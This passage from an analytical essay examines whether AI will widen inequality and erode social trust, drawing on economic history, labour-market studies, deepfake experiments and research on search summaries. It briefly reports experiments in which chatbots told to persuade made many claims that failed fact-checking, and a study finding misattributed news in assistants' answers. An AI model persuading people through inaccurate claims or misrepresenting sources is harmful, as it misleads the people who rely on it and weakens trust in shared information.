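Allen explains both phases with one model. New machinery increased the demand for capital, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. By the middle of the century they had accumulated as much capital as the new technology required, and wages then began to keep up with productivity. Allen therefore sees the surge in inequality as part of the growth process. He gives little weight to accidents such as bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive.

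Other historians have disputed this account. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer estimates of output and prices and found no fall in the labour share in the first half of the nineteenth century. His argument depends on the difference between two measures of real wages. One compares wages with the prices of what workers buy, such as bread and clothing, while the other, used to calculate labour's share of income, compares them with the prices of everything the country produces. British exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper, so a wage that bought only slightly more bread could still take up a growing share of a mill's revenue.

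On this measure, the labour share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits also took a larger share of income, but at the expense of landowners. Crafts concluded that economists who want a historical example of labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

Crafts and Allen agree that workers' living standards lagged behind output. In Crafts's figures, output per worker grew about 1.6 times as much as the buying power of earnings between 1770 and 1840. He argues that even this growth in earnings was fairly good, because population growth had risen from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% in the following half-century. He estimates that population growth this fast would have reduced real wages by about a quarter in earlier times.

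The revision supports the normal-technology view's claim that new technology spreads slowly. Crafts found that labour productivity grew by slightly less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, even though James Watt had patented his steam engine in 1769. But if Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution is a weak precedent for the view's concern that owners will take a larger share of income from workers. It is still a reasonable precedent for workers waiting decades before technology makes them much better off.

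### Automation and American wages

Recent American history is a stronger precedent for automation widening pay gaps between workers. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) attributed between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to a relative fall in the wages of groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Routine tasks, such as assembling parts or processing standard forms, follow explicit steps.

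The estimate covers differences between groups of workers. It does not explain why one graduate earns far more than another of the same age, or how much income goes to shareholders. It also covers older technology, such as industrial robots and conventional software. Large language models can draft contracts and write code, which many well-paid people do for work. The same mechanism could therefore hurt different workers, and it might even narrow the gap between graduates and everyone else.

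Still, the estimate shows that automation can greatly change a country's wages without a sudden shock or any loss of control over the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor do not cite it in support of their list, but it supports their concern about inequality better than the precedent they chose.

### What the evidence on AI shows so far

Three studies are central to the debate about AI and workers. They measure different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

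In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it.

The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) summarises the results in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*. He reports that productivity rose by 15% overall and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience performed as well as those with six months' experience. The assistant had learned from millions of earlier conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so it could pass on their methods to beginners.

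In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed since late 2022, even after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

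In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They found almost no effect on either, and their estimates rule out an average change of more than about 1%.

| Study | Design | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Staged introduction of an AI assistant at one company | More than 5,000 customer-support agents | Productivity up 15% on average and about 30% for novices and less skilled agents |
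| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Comparison of jobs with more and less exposure to AI | US payroll records covering millions of workers | Employment down 13% in relative terms for ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Comparison of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT | About 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations | Almost no change in earnings or hours |

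The call-centre study has the clearest design, but it measured performance, not pay. Other experiments had similar results. In a randomised experiment that Leigh cites, AI closed about three quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger lists further studies of professional writers and management consultants, but questions whether narrower performance gaps mean less inequality.

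When AI helps novices improve, employers may keep the gains. They may also pay veterans less once beginners can match them, which would narrow the pay gap by making the better-paid workers worse off. And every experiment that measures novices' improvement leaves out the people the company no longer needs to hire.

The call-centre results may be compatible with the payroll data, because an AI assistant can make a novice more valuable but can also help an experienced worker do the simple tasks that used to justify hiring a novice. Novices also learn from those tasks, so fewer people may become experts if novices stop doing them.

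The payroll evidence is weaker on causes. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and at about the same time technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began cutting jobs. Comparing workers within the same firm removes only some of this effect, because a firm that is short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first. In November 2026, Leigh still described the US data as showing hints of a hiring slowdown for young workers, and noted that studies from Denmark and Australia had found little evidence that AI was the cause.

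The Danish study has limits too. Its surveys ended in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents that could complete long tasks. Collective agreements cover most Danish workers, so pay may respond slowly when productivity changes. Humlum and Vestergaard's findings are good evidence that early chatbots did not disrupt the labour market, but they can't show what later systems will do.

None of the three studies shows the "massive job losses in specific occupations" that Narayanan and Kapoor list. The payroll data come closest, but the fall they show is among young workers, and the evidence that AI caused it is mixed.

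### Working conditions

AI can also make a job worse without changing its pay. On the podcast, Narayanan gave the example of teachers, who had to redesign tests and courses within a year or even a few months after companies released chatbots, because so many students were using them. The companies received the income while teachers did much of the extra work, a harm that a study of wages would not detect.

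Software on gig platforms has changed who controls a driver's job without eliminating the job. It often assigns work, sets prices and rates workers, who may have little chance to challenge its decisions. *AI Has a Labor Problem*, an article on Inequality.org, argues that gig workers' experiences are a good reason to doubt the World Bank's optimism about AI unless governments regulate it strongly. But working conditions also depend on the law and on workers' bargaining power, and there is much less systematic evidence about conditions than about employment.

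### Owners and workers

AI could reduce inequality among workers while increasing it overall. Suppose veterans in the invented economy earn 40 and novices earn 20. AI then takes over some of the veterans' tasks and helps novices with the rest, so each group earns 24. The wage gap has disappeared, but total wages have fallen from 60 to 48 and owners' income has risen from 40 to 56.

Leigh argues that AI could narrow wage gaps, but that automation also raises the return to wealth, which would help people who are already wealthy. He adds that a few companies could own the best models and charge the rest of the economy for access, like the owners of toll roads.

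In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), the economist Branko Milanović gives a more general reason to expect capital's share of income to rise. That share equals the rate of profit multiplied by the ratio of capital to output. Milanović expects production to use more capital per worker, and doubts that the rate of profit will fall enough to offset this. Since shareholders are generally well-off, a larger share for capital would also increase inequality between people.

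He could be wrong, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model the labour share holds steady or rises if AI creates enough well-paid tasks. Competition could also lower the price of AI, so that customers receive much of the benefit instead of shareholders. Experiments support the claim that AI narrows gaps within a job, at least in performance, but the claim that it widens the gap between owners and workers rests mainly on economic reasoning, and none of the three AI studies tested it.

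Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has modelled how large the shift could be. 虎嗅网's *当AI让GDP暴涨32%，劳动者却可能更穷* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, summarised its scenarios for the United States in 2030. In the most extreme one:

- Output is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI.
- The labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%.
- Total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital income is 81.4% higher.
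- Unemployment reaches 11.9%, and 17.9% among people who do cognitive work. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been.

Workers as a group lose almost nothing in this scenario, though some lose a lot, and nearly all the additional income goes to owners. Anthropic presented it as a scenario, not a forecast. In its mild scenario, AI affects only about 4% of the economy's tasks. The results vary so widely mainly because they depend on assumptions about what AI will be able to do, how quickly companies will adopt it and how many new tasks will appear.

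### A darker view of mobility

Many people at the top of the American income distribution are both workers and owners, so the contrast between the two groups is too simple for them. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) call this "homoploutia", meaning that the same people are rich in both wages and capital. They define the homoploutic class as people in the top tenth for all three of income from work, income from capital and total income. About 3% of Americans qualify, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans. They describe the rise of homoploutia as arguably the most important structural change in capitalism since the Second World War.

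Its members are well protected because their savings can support them if they lose a job, and their salaries can if the stock market falls. In 2022 they received an average of $20,548 each from capital, or more than $80,000 for a family of four, according to the Italian version of the essay, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale*. By contrast, about 60% of American households have a negligible income from capital.

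Milanović and Gilman expect AI to disrupt this arrangement. Managers and professionals joined the class by investing their high salaries, so a talented person with no inheritance could become wealthy. If AI reduces the pay for professional work, families that already own shares will still have that wealth to fall back on and may even become richer, while people who have only their skills will find it harder to join them. A smaller pay gap between professionals and other workers could then make a society less mobile.

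This is plausible, but far from certain. Since the early 1980s, the homoploutic class and income inequality have both grown while mobility between generations has fallen, but this doesn't show that one trend caused the others. AI could also open some professions to people who could not afford years of training, as the experiments with less educated workers suggest. The United States is also the extreme case. The class makes up only about 2% to 2.5% of the population in Germany, Italy and Sweden, so the same technology could have different effects there.

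### Rich and poor countries

Forecasters disagree even more about gaps between countries. *What will AI do to global inequality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the views of the World Bank and the UN Development Programme. The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2026 describes AI as "a lifeline" that developing countries should seize before they lose the chance. The UN Development Programme warns of "a new era of rising inequality between countries" after poorer countries spent half a century catching up.

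Both outcomes are possible because AI can supply expertise that poor countries lack and also replace expertise that they sell. A clinic with no specialist may benefit greatly from a system that gives decent medical advice. But India and the Philippines earn a lot by providing services to foreign companies, and Leigh argues that cheap machine expertise threatens this way of growing richer.

The task model is also less reassuring across borders. Within one country, new tasks and higher spending can partly make up for displacement. But if AI takes over work in the Philippines, the profits and the new tasks may appear in the United States.

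### How serious the harm could be

Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how much inequality AI will cause, and economists are divided. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* reports that economists have generally worried less than the public about drastic near-term job losses, but often share the concern about inequality. In one survey it cites, about half of Americans thought that greater use of AI would increase income inequality and polarise society.

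In Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, the more pessimistic one, labour's share of income fell by about ten percentage points over roughly half a century. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it falls by almost 15 points by 2030, which would give workers and governments far less time to adjust.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot easily use this scenario to support their ranking of risks, because it requires companies to adopt AI very rapidly, which they think is unlikely. If they are right about slow diffusion, inequality will probably grow more gradually, and new tasks will have more time to appear. Slow change can still do great harm, as American wages since the 1980s show, but the case for putting inequality first would then depend on how long the harm lasts and how many people it affects. If diffusion is fast, inequality could be much worse, but so could other risks that they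 rank lower.

### Redistribution and safety nets

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to redistribute the benefits of AI, compensate people who lose from automation, and strengthen social safety nets. They also recommend training workers, and taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They don't say how large the payments should be or who should receive them.

In the invented economy, redistribution could in principle compensate the workers. With no new tasks, workers lose 12 and owners gain 16. If the government took 12 from the owners and gave it to the workers, the workers would have their original 60 again and the owners would have 44, still more than the 40 they began with. As long as AI increases total output, there is enough to compensate everyone who loses. This calculation assumes that the tax does not discourage investment or lead owners to move their money abroad.

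Milanović considers more ambitious options. A guaranteed minimum income would support people who could not find work, but he warns that it might leave psychological and social problems unsolved. Governments could give every citizen shares in the leading AI companies and forbid citizens to sell them. Inequality would then not necessarily rise even if capital's share of income did. Or governments could nationalise the companies and distribute the profits through a public fund. Milanović thinks shared ownership and nationalisation would distribute income similarly, but nationalisation would also give the state control over a potentially dangerous technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to that, because they want to avoid concentrating control over AI.

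Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would rather influence which technologies companies develop, so that AI creates more tasks for people and governments have less inequality to correct afterwards. This would protect people's jobs as well as their incomes. But it is hard to predict which inventions will create good jobs, whereas a government can see who has lost income and pay them.

Redistribution also depends on political support, and owners who have gained the most from AI will have more money to spend on opposing higher taxes. Redistribution is harder still between countries. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American company's model has no claim on American tax revenue, and the Philippine government may have little power to tax the company's profits.

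## Social trust: fabricated evidence, persuasion and the news press

Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of social trust as a systemic harm but do not define social trust. Here the term means people's readiness to rely on strangers, institutions and shared sources of information. A buyer who pays a stranger before the parcel arrives shows social trust, and so does a voter who accepts an election result from officials she has never met. Social trust is harder to observe than inequality, which economists can follow through wages and profits.

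Losing social trust does harm when people stop relying on sources that deserve it, or can no longer tell which ones do. More trust isn't always better, because swindlers depend on it too. Losing trust is different from believing falsehoods, but large numbers of fake videos could cause both, by leading people to believe fakes and to dismiss genuine videos. Social trust is also different from trust in AI products, since a person may rely on a chatbot more each year and on newspapers less.

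AI could erode trust in at least three ways. It makes recordings easier to fake, so they are weaker evidence. Because it also makes text easy to produce, a careful letter is weaker evidence that the writer put effort into it or means what it says. And AI-generated answers may take readers, and the income they bring, away from news organisations.

### What a recording proves

Suppose someone accuses a politician of taking a bribe, and a neutral citizen thinks the allegation is 50% likely to be true. If it is true, there is a 50% chance that a recording of the deal will surface. If it is false, there is a 1% chance that a fake recording will surface.

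Among 1,000 such allegations, the 500 true ones produce 250 genuine recordings and the 500 false ones produce 5 fakes. So 250 of the 255 recordings are genuine, and by Bayes' rule the citizen who hears one should be 98% sure that the politician took the bribe.

Now suppose fakes become so easy to make that one surfaces for 25% of false allegations. The 500 false allegations produce 125 fakes, so only 250 of 375 recordings are genuine, and belief should reach only 67%. The genuine recordings are as good as before, but they are weaker evidence because the citizen can't tell them from the fakes.

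The effect also depends on what people believed beforehand:

| Belief before the recording | Belief after it, if fakes surface 1% of the time | Belief after it, if fakes surface 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a supporter) | 85% | 18% |
| 50% (a neutral citizen) | 98% | 67% |
| 90% (an opponent) | 99.8% | 95% |

The recording brings the supporter and the opponent close to agreement when fakes are rare. If fakes are common, the opponent remains nearly certain and the supporter remains unconvinced, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. This is perhaps the clearest way fabrication could damage a shared source of information without fooling anyone.

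When fakes are common, an innocent politician also benefits less from the absence of a recording. If none surfaces, the neutral citizen's belief that the politician is guilty should fall to 34% when fakes are rare, but only to 40% when they are common.

People have to guess how common fakes are, and they may guess too high. If the true rate is 1% but the citizen believes it is 25%, she will be only 67% confident when the evidence justifies 98%. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the guilty person's gain from such doubt the "liar's dividend". The gain requires only that people know convincing fakes exist. Its size depends on how common people think fakes are, and warnings in the news can raise that estimate as easily as fakes themselves.

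Reliable checks can restore most of a recording's lost value as evidence. If a forensic test caught nine fakes in ten and passed every genuine recording, the neutral citizen's belief would return to 95% even with fakes surfacing 25% of the time. A second recording from an independent witness would help too. Most people have neither when they watch a clip on their phones, and they may not be very good at spotting fakes by eye.

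Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to label video clips as real or AI-generated. They recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but they labelled as real 57% of the clips it had made from a written description, compared with 64% of the clips that were real. At these rates, a viewer who thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or made from text should put the chance that it is real at only about 53% after judging that it looks real. However, the participants knew that they were looking for fakes, and they had no information about who had posted a clip or whether anyone else had filmed the event.

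Courts have time and experts, but doubt can still help a defendant. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) examines digital evidence at the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes. A commander whose voice appears on a recording of an unlawful order may claim that someone cloned it. The paper argues that this claim can help the commander procedurally even if it never persuades the judges. Presumably this is because the prosecution must spend time and money answering it.

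### Testing the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the main experiments, five surveys with more than 15,000 American adults in total, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants read about it, and in two of the surveys others watched the video. They then saw an invented response from the politician. In one version, the politician said that nobody could know what was true any more. In another, the politician tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents for spreading a false story.

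Both responses worked against written reports. In the two surveys that compared text with video, they raised support for the politician by about 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first survey, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim that the story was misinformation.

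The claims mostly failed against video. The only exception was the appeal to supporters in the November 2022 survey, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the recent midterm elections and greater awareness of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two surveys.

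These results support the liar's dividend, but they are limited evidence about AI's effect on it. The effect was strongest for text, which people could fabricate long before AI. Schiff and colleagues also found only that calling a story misinformation worked at least as well as simply denying it, so some of the benefit may come from denial itself. However, they finished their research before realistic video generators were widely available, so their finding that false denials work poorly against video may be out of date.

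Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians averaged 4.4 and 4.1 among participants who read the false claim, and about 3 each among those who read the apology.

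The large gap is not very surprising, because an apology is a confession. The experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. In the researchers' own exploratory analysis, participants' belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. The rest may simply reflect the harm a politician suffers from admitting to being drunk at work. It may matter more that even people who had read one politician's apology rated the video, on average, almost exactly at "undecided" on whether someone had manipulated it. They apparently did not treat the footage as settling the matter.

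Neither team found good evidence that one false claim lowers trust in the media generally. Schiff and colleagues predicted that it would but mostly found no effect. Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect either, although participants who were more inclined to think the video was fake also trusted the media somewhat less. The causation could run in either direction, since people who already distrust the media may be quicker to suspect a forgery.

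The experiments show that people can protect their reputations by lying, at least for the few minutes between participants reading the story and answering the survey. They don't show that such lies make people less willing to believe later true stories. Thousands of false claims over many years might have that effect, but a short experiment can't detect it.

### When careful writing becomes cheap

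People often judge strangers by the trouble they have taken. A job applicant who writes about the employer's particular problem seems more serious than one who sends everybody the same letter. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. It works when good applicants find it easier or more worthwhile to send than poor ones do. If AI lets everyone write a tailored letter in seconds, the letter loses its value, like the recording in the bribery example, because more people who don't deserve to be believed can produce it.

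Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and they estimated each applicant's effort from the time between opening the advertisement and applying.

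Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort and predicted that the freelancer would finish the job. After AI writing tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

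Galdin and Silbert's best-known figures come from a simulation of the market before ChatGPT, with written proposals removed as a source of information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. The total value of the market to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%, so the main effect was to move work from more able freelancers to less able ones.

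The effect in practice was milder than in the simulation. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same platform in 2023, when the platform introduced its AI tool for some paying members. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%. Employers paid more attention to work history, and its correlation with replies rose by 22%. Cui, Dias and Ye found no evidence of change in wages or in the overall rates of hiring and completed jobs. However, their data cover only five months after the tool's introduction, and letters had lost about half of their value as a signal, whereas the simulation removed all of it.

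The market adapted, but in a way that probably hurts newcomers. Freelancers with no reviews used to be able to show their ability by writing a persuasive letter, which is now harder, while those with fifty good reviews don't need one. This is a small, measurable loss of trust in strangers. It comes from honest use of AI as much as from deception, because an able newcomer who uses AI to save time also makes everyone else's letters slightly less informative.

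Employers and applicants may both respond with more automation. In a 2025 podcast from the digital-rights organisation EFF, Narayanan said that employers use AI to sort through hundreds of applications for each job while applicants use it to send more, which he called an arms race. In Galdin and Silbert's data from Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release to 63 afterwards.

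The same reasoning should apply wherever people take effort as a sign of sincerity, as in letters to elected representatives, college essays or personal apologies. There is much less evidence for this. Freelance coding is a trade between strangers who may never deal with each other again, whereas a teacher or friend has many other ways to judge a writer's sincerity.

### Persuasion in conversation

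Persuasive chatbots matter to social trust mainly because people may come to suspect, reasonably, that a well-informed stranger online is a machine instructed to persuade them. A chatbot can change someone's opinion without reducing their trust in anything, but the suspicion becomes more reasonable as such machines get better at their task.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The study covered 707 issues, and the researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

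In these experiments, models moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to fill their messages with facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Using personal information to tailor arguments to each participant, which many people had expected to make AI persuasive, added less than one point. Extra training for persuasion also helped, making a small open-weight model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's much larger models. Controlling the biggest systems would therefore not prevent many people from having this ability.

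The most persuasive settings also produced less accurate claims. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on giving information, 62% of its claims passed fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

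Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still moved opinion about 4 points more than they did.

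The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at a similar length and speed. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when those claims were false.

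These experiments are the closest test so far of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that trained people can match AI at persuading people to act against their own interests. Most of them don't test it directly, because changing your view of a policy needn't be against your interests. But in the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

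Persuading someone to give to charity is very different from persuading them to hand over their savings to a thief. Giving costs the donor money, but many people want to help children and may be glad to have given. Narayanan and Kapoor also made the prediction particularly for teams of people with simple automated tools, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats this. The canvassers and debaters worked alone, with copying and pasting disabled. With a library of prepared answers, they might have closed part of the gap.

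So the prediction still holds as worded, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast with chess assumes that computing speed matters little in persuasion, yet speed was the advantage in these written conversations. Narayanan told EFF that he didn't believe in a "magic piece of text" that could make people believe something against their will. The AI systems won without such a text, by making a large number of ordinary claims.

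The effects also shrank over time. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Participants were also paid to take part, and they spent a median of 14 minutes in the political conversations. Few voters will give a campaign's chatbot that much attention. These limits fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what AI can do and how much it changes society.

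### AI answers and the income of the press

For about two decades, websites let search engines use their pages in return for visitors. Publishers could earn money from those visitors through advertising or subscriptions. In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the search results, a standard feature in the United States. Publishers complained that readers who got an answer from the summary no longer visited the page it came from. Google replied that the summaries help people find useful sites.

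Experience with news aggregators partly supports Google. When Google News shut down in Spain, Spanish publishers lost visitors because the service had been sending readers to them. But Google News mostly showed headlines and links, while an AI summary may tell readers all they wanted to know.

Three studies have measured the effect of the summaries in different ways. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults. Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) used a browser extension to hide the summaries from randomly chosen participants. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly live in countries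 that did not yet have the summaries.

| Study | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | March 2025 | People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one |
| Agarwal and Sen | Two weeks | Clicks on ordinary results fell by 38% to 40% where summaries appeared |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | December 2023 to December 2024 | Search visits to English Wikipedia fell by about 5% |

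Pew's comparison is the weakest evidence that the summaries reduce clicks, because Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions, and people who ask a simple question may be less likely to click anyway. Agarwal and Sen's random assignment avoids this problem. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, the business school ISB's account of the experiment, puts the fall at 39.8%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) puts it at 38% and adds that users reported no greater satisfaction.

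The fall of almost 40% is compatible with the fall of 5% because it applies only to searches that produce a summary, which were 18% of searches in Pew's data. If summaries cut clicks by 38% on those searches, which would otherwise have produced as many clicks per search as the rest, total clicks would fall by about 7%. English Wikipedia's loss should be somewhat smaller, because only about 40% of its readers live in the United States. The total loss will grow if Google shows summaries more often.

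None of these studies measured the income of news organisations, and Wikipedia is not a newspaper and runs no advertising. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, in which the median member's visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier. The other evidence might lead one to expect a drop of about that size, but the association's members have an interest in the result, and a comparison with the previous year can't isolate the effect of AI.

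Losing 5% or 10% of search visits would hurt a newspaper already close to closing, but most others could bear it. Social trust would suffer later, if papers cut reporters and nobody attended council meetings or checked the mayor's claims. Researchers have good evidence that summaries reduce clicks, but much less evidence on whether the lost clicks have led to fewer reporters. People who read summaries may also be well informed for now, so the damage is hard to notice until the reporting behind the summaries becomes scarce.

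AI assistants could also harm the press by misrepresenting its reporting. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. If an assistant attributes an invented statement to a broadcaster, people may blame the broadcaster. The journalists tested versions from mid-2025, so current assistants may do better or worse, and the study did not measure whether the errors changed anyone's trust.

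### Do the proponents contradict themselves?

Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that people worry too much about AI in elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), they reviewed cases collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They judged that half were not intended to deceive, and that the other half could have been made cheaply without AI. They argued the same about election manipulation in their 2025 guide. Yet their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, published between the two, lists eroded social trust among the harms.

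Other evidence supports their scepticism about deepfakes. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from 2020 with 5,724 Americans, in which deepfakes fooled people no more than other false news did. Those deepfakes were cruder than today's. According to the notes to Narayanan's EFF interview, "cheapfakes", which use ordinary editing or a misleading caption, seem to build political support at least as well as deepfakes.

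The two positions can both be true. The review of deepfakes covers whether AI makes voters believe false things, but social trust also depends on whether they believe true ones. A politician could escape punishment by dismissing a genuine recording even if no deepfake had ever changed a vote. Freelancers' letters and newspapers' income have nothing to do with election deepfakes.

But the argument that deception was already easy applies to trust as well. In the bribery example, AI weakens recordings as evidence only if it makes fakes noticeably more common, or makes people think it has. If political operatives could always produce fakes easily and seldom did, fakes may be hardly more common now. Any loss of trust would then have to come mostly from exaggerated fear of fakes, so people who warn loudly about deepfakes would be part of the cause, and Narayanan and Kapoor's efforts to calm the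 public would be a modest remedy.

Their review draws on an election database, so it leaves out private disputes, where the worry about trust is stronger. A political campaign can easily pay an actor or a video editor a few hundred dollars, but that cost would have deterred most people from forging a recording of a neighbour, a teacher or a former partner. AI probably makes the greatest difference in these disputes, which no journalist will investigate.

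Deepfakes can do damage even when viewers don't believe them, so counting only the voters they deceive would miss some of the harm. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a forgery, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

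Conditions have also changed since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, though nobody has yet shown that this decided an election. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor can hold both positions, as long as they base their case for eroded trust mainly on the press and everyday dealings between strangers, and only slightly on election deepfakes.

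### How much of the decline is due to AI

Trust has fallen in the United States. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, the share of adults who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Gallup has recorded a steeper fall for the news media. In 1976, 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news properly. That share had fallen to 34% by 2022 and to 28% by September 2025.

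ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so generative AI can't have caused most of this. The further six-point fall in trust in the media came late enough for generative AI to have contributed, but the same period included a bitter presidential election and repeated attacks on journalists by politicians. Surveys like these can't separate the causes, and researchers have had the same difficulty determining how much harm social media has done.

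There is good evidence that AI has caused several changes narrower than a general loss of trust. AI summaries reduced clicks to websites, AI writing tools made job applications less informative, and AI systems changed political opinions in experiments, mostly for a short time. No study discussed here shows that AI has made people less willing to trust one another in general, and experiments testing whether false claims about deepfakes directly affect trust in the media mostly found no effect. A convincing test would need to compare similar places that received the same AI product at different times, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did for Wikipedia, but measure trust instead of clicks.

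Trust was already low and the press was already short of money, which fits the claim that AI amplifies existing instabilities. But these earlier problems also make the claim hard to test. If trust keeps falling at its old rate, it will be unclear whether AI contributed a lot or nothing.

Few people have tried to estimate how severe the harm could be. Grohmann, Halle and Appel call false deepfake claims a potential threat to democracy, but an experiment with 182 people falls well short of establishing that. Galdin and Silbert come closest to a monetary estimate, with a simulation in which one freelance market loses 1% of its value, but most of what makes trust valuable has no market price.

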